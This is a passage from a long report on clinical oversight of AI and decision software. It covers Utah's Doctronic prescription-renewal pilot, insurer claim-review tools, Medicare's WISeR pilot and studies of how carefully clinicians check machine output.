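Another way to draw the line is by who may hold a medical licence. In November 2026, the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, announced a policy that AI should not be licensed as a physician. The association can't bind state legislatures. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Utah officials have put a similar idea to their medical board. The State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*, list physician licensure as one possible long-term model, with an FDA evaluation followed by a "digital residency" under state monitoring.

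### How Utah's system renews a prescription

In the US, states regulate doctors and the federal government regulates medical devices. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can work with another state regulator to set aside particular rules for one company for a limited time. In October 2025 the office signed a contract with Doctronic, a New York startup, and published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state agreed not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct when Doctronic's software authorises a prescription renewal. The same protection covers doctors whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber.

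The service opened to patients in January 2026. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a national network that records which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks why the patient takes the medicine and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the records conflict, it passes the request to a doctor who works with Doctronic.

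The software can't start a new medicine or change a dose. It can renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but not for injections or controlled drugs, including painkillers with a risk of addiction. Patients pay $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), and must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

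The case for the service is that it improves access to treatment. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) argues that faster renewals could prevent gaps in treatment and the hospital visits that follow. A state memo cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Without the service, someone in that position who is about to run out of blood pressure tablets may have to wait several weeks for more.

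The case for trying the program was stronger than the evidence available before launch. Doctronic's proposal cites its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, and the study did not test whether an old treatment still suits the patient, which a renewal depends on.

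### Three phases of review

The contract reduces doctors' involvement in three steps. Utah later changed how it counts the first step, as its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Phase | Renewals covered | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At first, the first 250 patients in total; now, the first 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
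| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| 3 | All later ones | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

Phase 1 is at A2 on the scale from A0 to A4, because a doctor has to approve each case. Phase 2 crosses the delegation boundary into A3. The prescription will still carry a doctor's name, but the state says that doctors may approve renewals "through the protocol" they set for the software. A patient could reasonably take the name to mean that a doctor had considered their request, when in Phase 2 nobody will have considered it before the pharmacy fills the prescription.

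Sources differ on how closely doctors will check the software in Phase 2. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes doctors reviewing a 10% sample, whereas the contract requires a doctor to review every case afterwards. Reviewing only 10% would leave about 900 of every 1,000 renewals unchecked.

The change to counting renewals by group makes the rule stricter, and moving to Phase 2 also requires the office's approval. But the office does not define the groups in its explanation. The contract's medicine list has at least nine classes, including cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. If those are the groups, some contain very different medicines. The class for inflammation and pain includes both cetirizine, a hay fever tablet, and prednisone, a steroid that can raise blood sugar and thin the bones. Doctors could then approve 250 renewals,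 mostly for allergy tablets and inhalers, and prednisone would move to Phase 2 with them.

Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250 well-chosen cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (three divided by 250).

Fierce Healthcare reported that the service was still in Phase 1 seven months after its launch. In its first nine months, to the end of September, the software completed fewer than 600 renewals, enough to fill at most two groups of 250, which suggests that few groups have moved on since. The contract's first term ended in October 2026, and any extension was up to the office. In November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

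### Whether doctors agreed with the software 91% or 97% of the time

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Both of the agreement figures being cited cover only the cases in which the software recommended renewal.

Out of 1,000 cases, the software would recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor to review them approved 91%, or about 655, and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the other 65. A second doctor then reviewed those 65. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, or about 698, so the second doctor must have approved about 43 of the 65. That leaves about 22 that neither doctor would approve on the information available.

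The 97% figure favors the software because the second doctor could only raise it. Nobody reviewed the 655 approved renewals a second time. If a second doctor had reviewed those too and queried 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 596 of the 720, or 83%. The fairest figure depends on whether one doctor's doubt should be enough to delay a renewal, which is probably the case for a blood thinner but probably not for a hay fever tablet.

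State officials report in their slides for the medical board that doctors agreed with the software as often as with each other. A proper test would require two doctors to review the same ordinary cases separately, without seeing the software's recommendation. But in the procedure Fierce Healthcare describes, the second doctor saw only disputed cases.

All of these doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the software had collected. Their high approval rate isn't enough by itself to show that the renewals were safe. Utah could test how carefully the doctors were checking by slipping in a few requests with known problems.

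TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the doctors considered 69% of the software's escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, the surgeon who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. State officials welcomed the caution and wrote that they "aren't rushing" to reduce it. Tuning the system would resemble a laboratory loosening its rules for releasing results. It would change the system the doctors had tested, so the earlier agreement figures might no longer apply.

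The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained the company's reports to the state, and the radio station KUER published the results on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the software completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter.

That is hard to reconcile with a system that recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The two figures probably have different denominators. Many people may have dropped out, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine that was not on the list, and the 72% may cover only requests that reached a recommendation. If so, the software has helped a far smaller share than 72% of the people who tried it.

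Reviewers also flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both doctors disagreed with the software, or about 2% if they reviewed roughly 600. In Phase 1, a doctor could stop these renewals before the patient got the medicine, but in Phase 2 a doctor would discover them afterwards. In Phase 3, a sample of 5% to 10% of renewals would include, on average, only about one of the 13.

Doctronic has reported no adverse events, and 10 volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its figures for the state. Three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents and rated the known disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. It also said the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most of the relevant measurements for later phases. No one has yet shown that patients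 who used the service missed fewer doses.

### Laboratory results the software does not see

A pharmacy record shows that a patient collected their tablets, but not how the tablets affected them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) lists what a full medical record could add, including blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from a hospital stay. The software asks patients whether they have had the appropriate tests, but a patient may not know the results or what they mean.

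Suppose a patient takes chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can lower potassium to dangerous levels. She feels well, takes the drug as prescribed and answers every question truthfully. The software approves the renewal, and so does the reviewing doctor, who has the same answers. Only a blood test would show that her potassium is low. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, describe this limit: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The doctor's agreement with the software is no evidence that the renewal is safe, because the doctor doesn't have her potassium level either.

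Utah's officials reply that ordinary renewals are often no better informed than the software's. Busy practices process them in queues, and the covering doctor may give each one little attention. A Utah pharmacist can already give a patient an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. This is a fair objection to comparing the software with an ideal doctor. But the officials concede that they have little precise data on how carefully doctors review renewals, and that records matter most in the care of chronic disease, which Doctronic's service is for.

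The officials considered three options. Utah could require access to the patient's record or a free video visit before any renewal, make Doctronic recommend one of these and document why a patient declined, or change nothing. They chose the second because a strict requirement would exclude many of the people with the worst access to care.

The officials argued that little safety would be lost, since the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the same memo gives as an example of when kidney tests matter, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test. For chlorthalidone, the officials themselves proposed requiring a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

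They proposed other safeguards for riskier medicines. Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a doctor after about 90 days and need current laboratory results on file. They also wanted flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, removed from the list. The state has since removed it, along with the headache drug butalbital. Clinicians who reviewed the list before the launch had recommended removing other drugs, but flecainide remained on it.

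The memo also criticises Doctronic's terms of service, which denied any doctor–patient relationship and limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Officials wanted those terms removed for renewals, and the state now tells the public that companies in its programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The contract still waives the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, so a patient's next doctor may not learn what the software asked or why it approved the drug.

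### The medical board asks for a suspension

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the service only after it had opened. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked for the service's immediate suspension. They argued in a letter that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who renew without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, speaking only for himself, said in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that officials had in effect told members about the programme without giving them a say in it.

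The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the state could cancel it at any time, and that the board's role was advisory. Its main argument was that a doctor was approving every renewal, so the service already met the standard of care.

That answers a complaint about Phase 1, but the board's worry applies more strongly to later phases. Phase 1 is meant to decide whether doctors can stop approving each renewal, so the safety their approval provides isn't evidence that renewals will be safe without it.

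Other critics focused on this step. In May, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". In June, the American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until clear, independently validated evidence showed they were safe and effective. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had pointed out in March that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. She also warns in Mello (2026), *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, that patients could lose useful check-ups, because doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see the patient.

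Officials have since accepted part of the criticism. They started an outside evaluation, formed a working group with the board and appointed an advisory group that includes Mello.

The federal position is less settled. Doctronic's executives regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. The Cures Act exemption already fits the software poorly, because it deals directly with patients, and will fit worse in Phase 2, when no professional will review a recommendation before it takes effect. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. IDx-DR, by contrast, needed the agency's authorisation before it could screen patients by itself.

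### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah authorised software to recommend a first prescription. Nolla Health's system assesses adults with mild or moderate acne and proposes a cream or gel from a short list. According to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), this is the first such route any state has approved, and doctors must review every case.

The conditions are tighter than Doctronic's were. Two independent doctors must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The system has to turn away anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, and it can't prescribe tablets. Its operator can apply to move to retrospective review only after the system has agreed with doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and missed no patient it should have excluded. After a severe adverse event in the later stages, doctors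 would again have to approve every case.

Doctronic's contract lists the measures the company must report, including doctors' agreement with the software, but doesn't set levels it must reach. Under the acne rule, Doctronic's 91% agreement result would fail and its 97% result would pass, so a threshold is of little use unless the regulator also specifies whose agreement counts.

Two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, have contracts for refills, and another, Expect Fitness, has one for physical therapy. Officials asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state's expanded programme includes outside evaluators.

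### Staged transfer or creep in scope

On a favourable reading, Utah is openly giving software decisions that it usually takes over unnoticed. The state published the contract, limited its term and the medicines it covers, kept doctors reviewing renewals at the start, and required monthly reports. It has also responded to evidence by removing two drugs and requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions in each group instead of 250 patients overall. Pharmacists know which renewals come from the software and can send any of them to a doctor. A clinic whose doctors approve queued refills without reading them has none of these safeguards and no published error rate.

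The order of events supports a less favourable reading. Utah approved software for first prescriptions while volunteers were still checking Doctronic's figures on refills, and before anyone had measured whether refills by software helped patients. Each approval covers a separate product with its own rules, so the acne system does not formally depend on Doctronic's results. But the state says it started with refills because the task is narrow, and it moved on to diagnosis within nine months. Mello describes a related danger, "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption, with less scrutiny than the tool faced at the start. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs to its list.

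On the evidence up to November, the favourable reading fits the refill programme better. Doctors still approved renewals in Phase 1, the state had made the rules stricter, and officials would have to decide explicitly to let the software act alone. The programme as a whole is harder to defend, because its scope has grown faster than the independent evidence.

Phase 2 would test the software in its new role, as the FDA's advisers required for AutoPap, but patients would receive their medicines before a doctor saw the request. During Phase 1, Utah could learn much of the same by having independent doctors review a random sample of renewals with the patients' full records and recent blood tests, without seeing the software's recommendation. If they rejected many renewals that Doctronic's own doctors had approved, the missing data would be the likely reason, and the state would know which medicines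 to hold back.

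## What happens when a clinician signs off on a machine's output

During the first phase of Utah's renewal programme, a doctor must approve each prescription the software recommends. Many other tools also rely on a clinician's sign-off. A log can show that someone signed, but not whether they read the output or would have reached the same answer alone. Simulations, workplace observation and lawsuit documents give a better idea of how much review lies behind a signature.

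### AI-drafted replies to patients

Patients at many US hospitals can message their doctors through an online portal, and the number of messages has grown quickly. Epic, the medical records company, uses OpenAI's models to draft replies, which a clinician can edit, send or discard.

In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer specialists in Boston answered messages from imaginary patients. The doctors first wrote their own replies, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160.

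The researchers sorted the content of each reply into ten categories, such as advice on self-care or an instruction to come in. The mix of content in the edited replies was much the same as in the drafts, and very different from that in the replies doctors had written themselves. GPT-4's drafts included more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, but were less likely to include an instruction to come in or an account of what the doctor would do next.

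The doctors also agreed with each other more after seeing the model's drafts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.10 without drafts and 0.52 with them. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment as well as its wording, and ask how far this still counts as decision support.

The instructions may explain part of the result. Someone editing a long, mostly correct draft has little reason to cut it to 34 words, and more consistent replies could be better ones. But in 11 of their 156 assessments of the 100 drafts (two doctors assessed some drafts), the doctors saw a risk of severe harm if the draft went out unedited, and in one they saw a risk of death. This was usually because GPT-4 had misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to make the urgency clear.

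Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch such mistakes. They gave 20 practising primary-care doctors a simulated inbox with AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unchanged and missed about two-thirds of the errors overall. In roughly a quarter of cases, then, a doctor edited the draft but left the mistake in, so a hospital that treated edits as evidence of review would have counted those cases as successes.

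Clinicians in real hospitals seem less willing to use the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians in pilots used them, and that those who did nearly always had to edit them. Use was higher in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a hospital where staff and patients did not communicate in English, with clinicians starting from the draft in 58% of replies. When clinicians kept more than a tenth of a draft, they typically kept about 86% of it.

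At that hospital, clinicians wrote faster with a draft but spent longer reading before they acted, so they saved no time overall. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests they were reading the drafts. However, a hospital that bought the tool to save time might press clinicians to read faster. Neither source shows how many wrong drafts reached real patients.

### Nurses and call handlers

Nurses at NHS Direct, a telephone triage line that began in England in 1998, worked all day with a computer program. It gave them questions to ask callers and then recommended what the caller should do, such as see a doctor or go to hospital. *Knowledge, technology and nursing* (Hanlon, Strangleman and colleagues, 2005) describes the program as management's attempt to standardise the advice. The nurses put practice and experience first and treated the program as a tool.

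Greatbatch, Hanlon and colleagues (2005), in *Telephone triage, expert systems and clinical expertise*, likewise found that nurses relied on their own expertise and departed from the program's intended use. An experienced nurse could also steer the questions towards the recommendation she already thought right. The log would then show that she had agreed with the software, although she had made the decision herself, so recorded agreement alone can't establish whether the clinician or the software made a decision.

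The program also influenced the nurses, who over time absorbed its questions into their own knowledge. This made it hard to tell whether a recommendation came from the nurse or the program. When nurses using different programs triaged the same ambulance calls, their recommendations varied widely, though differences between the nurses may explain some of the variation.

Later services gave similar work to people without clinical training. For *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* (2013), Pope, Halford and colleagues spent nearly 500 hours watching staff use one triage program in three English services: an emergency ambulance line, a new urgent care line and an out-of-hours service run by general practitioners. Ambulance call handlers had 12 days' training on the program and needed no clinical qualification.

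These call handlers had less authority than the nurses, but they still found ways around the software. One sent an ambulance to an anxious elderly woman even though the program had not recommended it. The woman had difficulty hearing and speaking, and would otherwise have had to explain herself to a third service. The call handler justified the decision partly by saying, "I haven't done an override recently", which suggests she thought of overrides as something to ration.

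At the out-of-hours service, call handlers often left the program before it reached a recommendation so that they could book the caller an appointment. Managers also accepted that staff should not put dying patients through the full set of questions. Supervisors audited calls at all three services but tolerated a good deal of discretion. Pope and colleagues think this discretion helped make the system workable.

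In these examples, the call handlers departed from the program because of what they learned by talking to the caller, such as that she was frightened or wanted to see a doctor. They were less able to recognise when the program had misjudged a symptom. Two of the services therefore added clinical supervisors, usually nurses or paramedics, for difficult calls. One call handler said that without a supervisor, staff would always err on the side of caution and might send unnecessary ambulances.

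A supervisor can help only with the calls she hears about. Suppose one supervisor covers 20 call handlers who each take five calls an hour. If she reviewed all 100 calls, she would have 36 seconds for each, so the call handlers have to choose which ones to refer to her. This means that people without clinical training decide whether the program's answer needs checking.

Staffing can therefore shift a decision from clinicians to the software even when the software stays the same. A nurse and a call handler may ask the same questions and get the same recommendation, but the nurse is better able to reject it for clinical reasons. A call handler at the out-of-hours service said that the program let non-clinical staff do triage for half the cost of a nurse. Once a service has made that saving, it can't easily return the decision to clinicians, because it no longer employs enough of them.

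Before the program arrived, ambulance call handlers had mostly taken a name and address and sent an ambulance. Afterwards they had long and difficult conversations about symptoms, and many found the work more demanding, so the change was not simply a loss of skill. The study shows how people worked with the program, but it did not measure how often the program or the staff were wrong.

### Insurers' doctors and their software

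A call handler who disagrees with the software can often send help anyway. A doctor whose patient's insurer refuses to pay has fewer options, since the patient may be unable to afford the treatment. The doctor's decision formally stands, but the insurer's software may have pre-empted it by determining whether it can be carried out.

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had used a system called PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors signed refusals in batches: "We literally click and submit."

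Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching diagnosis codes to tests, did not use AI and mostly covered inexpensive procedures. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. A claim refused at that stage leaves the patient with a bill but does not stop the treatment, though it might discourage them from having it again.

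Cigna's other points don't show that the doctors reviewed the claims. A doctor who signed a refusal after 1.2 seconds almost certainly applied no medical judgement to it. If matching codes was enough to decide a claim, the company could have described the refusals as automated and published their error rate.

nH Predict, a program from a company owned by UnitedHealth, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients' families alleged that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for care that patients still needed, against the advice of their own doctors. UnitedHealth replied that the program does not make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed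 those for breach of contract to proceed.

The families also alleged an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. But by their own account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% can't be applied to the other 99,800 refusals. The lack of appeals in those cases isn't evidence that the program was accurate either, because a sick patient may leave or pay without appealing.

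The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told the staff who used the estimates to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's prediction. If the target applied to each patient, staff could depart from a predicted 20-day stay by less than five hours. Under such a target, employees may be formally allowed to disagree with the program but unable to do so in practice.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

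Medicare has traditionally required advance approval for only a few services. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can request approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. Private companies use AI to help with both kinds of review.

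The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, lets the companies' software approve a request alone but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review a refusal. Approvals can therefore be at A3 on the scale from A0 to A4, while refusals should be no higher than A2. This division is sensible because a wrong approval mainly costs Medicare money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment. FocalPoint, by contrast, acts alone when it clears a smear, and that is when its mistakes are most dangerous to patients.

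The payment rules work against this safeguard. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, so the clinicians who sign refusals work for businesses that profit from those refusals. Warren County, New Jersey, lists several protections in its published questions and answers on the pilot. CMS audits decisions, reduces payment for inaccurate ones and can remove a company from the pilot. The company also bears the cost of each repeat review, however often the doctor resubmits the request.

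The financial penalty appears to be small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the pilot's records and found that low quality scores reduce payments by 5% to 10%. If payment rises in proportion to refusals, a company that lost 10% could make up the loss by refusing about 11% more. It would still lose the payment for any refusal that a patient overturned on appeal, but the nH Predict case suggests that few patients appeal.

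The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, issued a decision on WISeR in May 2026. GAO concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims from Medicare's usual contractors to the new companies (*U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, 2026). The contractors still issue the approval or denial but have to follow the companies' findings. GAO did not examine whether clinicians or software make the decision inside each company. The health department replied that the pilot changes no rules about what Medicare covers.

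According to EFF, records from the first three months show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose services for which it suspected many claims were unjustified.

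Figures from Texas are more informative but hard to interpret. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) cites a *Washington Post* analysis in which 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. Out of every 100 requests, then, 38 were refused at first and 22 of those were later approved. If the human review was the one that CMS requires before any refusal, clinicians rejected more than half of the software's proposed refusals, which would suggest that they scrutinized them. If it came after a clinician had already signed the refusal, clinicians had signed many refusals that were later overturned. Doctors may also have supplied missing documents between the two decisions.

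At a public session in July 2025, CMS officials did not explain how much review a clinician would have to do, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The public also knows little about the companies' AI systems, including how often the software recommends a refusal and how often a clinician disagrees.

Patients can lose access to treatment without anyone signing a refusal, and the rule that a clinician must review refusals doesn't help those who are still waiting for an answer. The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but EFF found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals cited by Hanson, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

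The companies mostly blamed a rushed start. Genzeon, which had 459 decision letters outstanding in New Jersey, took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, the company in Arizona, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Innovaccer, the company in Ohio, had warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that federal officials maintain that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs.

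The letters between CMS and the companies show that CMS was monitoring the companies and demanding changes. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that patients lost treatment they needed. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that in July the Senate voted along party lines against taking up a proposal to end the pilot.

### Laws that require a clinician to refuse

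Several states have made it illegal for software alone to refuse care. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed physician or another qualified professional to make any refusal on medical grounds. The insurer's software must also take account of the patient's medical history and circumstances. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, also require insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have an appropriate professional review refusals.

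These laws stop an insurer from sending refusals that no clinician has seen. But they mainly specify who must sign, and a doctor who clicks through a batch in a few seconds could appear to comply. Arizona's law, passed in 2025, goes further by requiring the insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgement. That would rule out signing in batches, although a regulator would still need records of how long each review took and what the reviewer opened to check compliance.

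### The alert that a drug company paid for

A doctor can read a recommendation carefully and still not know why it appeared. Practice Fusion supplied electronic records to doctors' practices, often for free. In January 2020, it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations by the US Justice Department. The company admitted that it had sought and received kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer in return for building an alert that would increase prescriptions of the manufacturer's products.

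The manufacturer paid nearly $1 million, and its marketing staff helped design the alert. News reports identified it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, which later pleaded guilty to charges that covered these payments. The alert prompted doctors to record the patient's pain and plan treatment, and it listed options that included opioids. It ran from 2016 to 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Prosecutors said doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not.

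That comparison doesn't prove that the alert caused the extra prescriptions, because the two groups of doctors may have had different patients. The documents are much stronger evidence of what the companies intended. The companies expected the prompt to sell enough drugs to justify the payment, even though doctors were free to ignore it.

This is pre-emption for commercial gain. A licensed doctor signed every prescription, and nobody had to hide the patient's record or block an alternative. Checking the recommendation against the patient's symptoms could not have shown the doctor that a drug company had helped to write it. Override rates would not have revealed the problem either, because even if doctors dismissed 99% of 230 million alerts, they would still have acted on 2.3 million.

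### Blame for disagreeing with AI

Clinicians may also sign because they expect to be blamed if they refuse. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation by asking 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit. A radiologist had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer, and the researchers varied what the AI had found.

| What the AI did | Jurors against the radiologist, brain bleed | Jurors against the radiologist, lung cancer |
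|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, but jurors were much harsher when the AI had been right. A radiologist who agreed with a wrong AI fared little better than one who had no AI. Jurors were more lenient when they also learned how often the AI made mistakes, presumably because this gave the radiologist a reason to doubt it.

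The experiment covered only missed disease, not cases where a radiologist followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a biopsy. Still, a radiologist who knew of these results would have a reason to follow up every mark, as two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied how about 2,000 US adults, as potential jurors, judged doctors' treatment decisions. When the AI recommended standard care, jurors blamed a doctor less for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce blame. Together, these experiments suggest that jurors see a correct or conventional recommendation as a warning the doctor should have heeded.

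Both studies used short written cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion among jurors, and most real malpractice claims settle before trial, so the studies are better evidence of what people find blameworthy than of what courts will do. But a doctor's fear of being sued can affect her decisions even if she is mistaken about the law.

### What surveys of doctors can show

In an American Medical Association survey of almost 1,200 US physicians in late 2024, 66% said they used some form of AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier. The most common uses were paperwork, such as notes, billing codes and discharge instructions. Only 12% used it to help with diagnosis. Physicians most often chose stronger oversight as the regulatory step that would increase their trust in AI. The tools and their use have spread since then, so these usage figures are probably too low for 2026.

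Doctors are more suspicious of AI when insurers use it. In another of the association's surveys from the same period, 61% of doctors worried that insurers' AI was increasing refusals or would increase them.

Surveys like these show how many doctors say they use AI and what worries them, but not how carefully they check its output. In Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, radiologists had a lower opinion of AI advice, but this did not help them reject its errors. A doctor who sincerely says she always checks the output may still miss most of its mistakes, as the doctors in Biro's simulation did.

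### What would count as meaningful review

A reviewer needs enough time, information the software may have missed, and the authority to refuse. But someone with all three can still fail to notice errors, so an organisation also has to measure how many its reviewers catch.

| Requirement | Evidence that reviewers have it | Evidence that they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Reviews take about as long as reading the relevant record | An average of 1.2 seconds a claim |
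| Information | Reviewers can see the full record and who designed the advice | Doctors did not know that a drug maker had paid for an alert |
| Authority to refuse | Reviewers disagree without a penalty or a target to meet | Staff must stay within 1% of a prediction |
| Detection of errors | Reviewers reject wrong outputs far more often than right ones | Doctors send wrong drafts unedited |

The time a review needs depends on the task. A clinician can check the wording of an appointment reminder in seconds, but checking a refusal of surgery may require reading several years of notes. An organisation could measure this time by asking clinicians to decide a sample of cases without the software. If they need six minutes per case and the rota allows one minute for each review, reviewers can't be repeating the work. They may still catch obvious mistakes, and the organisation should then describe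 the review as a check for those.

More time won't help if the reviewer has only the information the software had, as can happen in Utah's physician review. A nurse on the telephone can ask another question, and an insurer's doctor can call the treating doctor, and either could learn something that changes the decision.

Authority is harder to observe, because an organisation rarely forbids disagreement. It may instead require an explanation for every refusal, rank staff by how often they agree or, as with WISeR, earn more from one answer than the other. One test is whether reviewers' decisions change when the organisation removes the target or pays the same for both answers. Another is whether a clinician with no stake in the result reaches the same decisions.

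The organisation could measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some in their ordinary work, with the safeguards described earlier. Suppose it inserts 50 wrong outputs among several thousand and the reviewers reject 40. They caught 80% of the planted errors, and their true catch rate is plausibly between about 67% and 89%. The organisation would also have to count how many correct outputs they rejected, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. Rejecting 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones would be good evidence that the reviewers were exercising judgement.

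For an insurer, the planted errors should include software recommendations to refuse requests that meet the coverage rules. CMS could do this in WISeR without waiting for appeals, which reveal only the mistakes that patients contest. It could also publish how often each company's clinicians reject a proposed refusal and how long they spend reviewing each one.

Some reviewers will fail such a test. The organisation could then give them more time, show them only the more doubtful cases, or ask them to decide before they see the software's answer. If none of this works, it should treat the software as an autonomous system and hold it to the standard of evidence that regulators applied to AutoPap and IDx-DR. Keeping the signature would leave the clinician responsible for errors that the organisation knows they are unlikely to catch.
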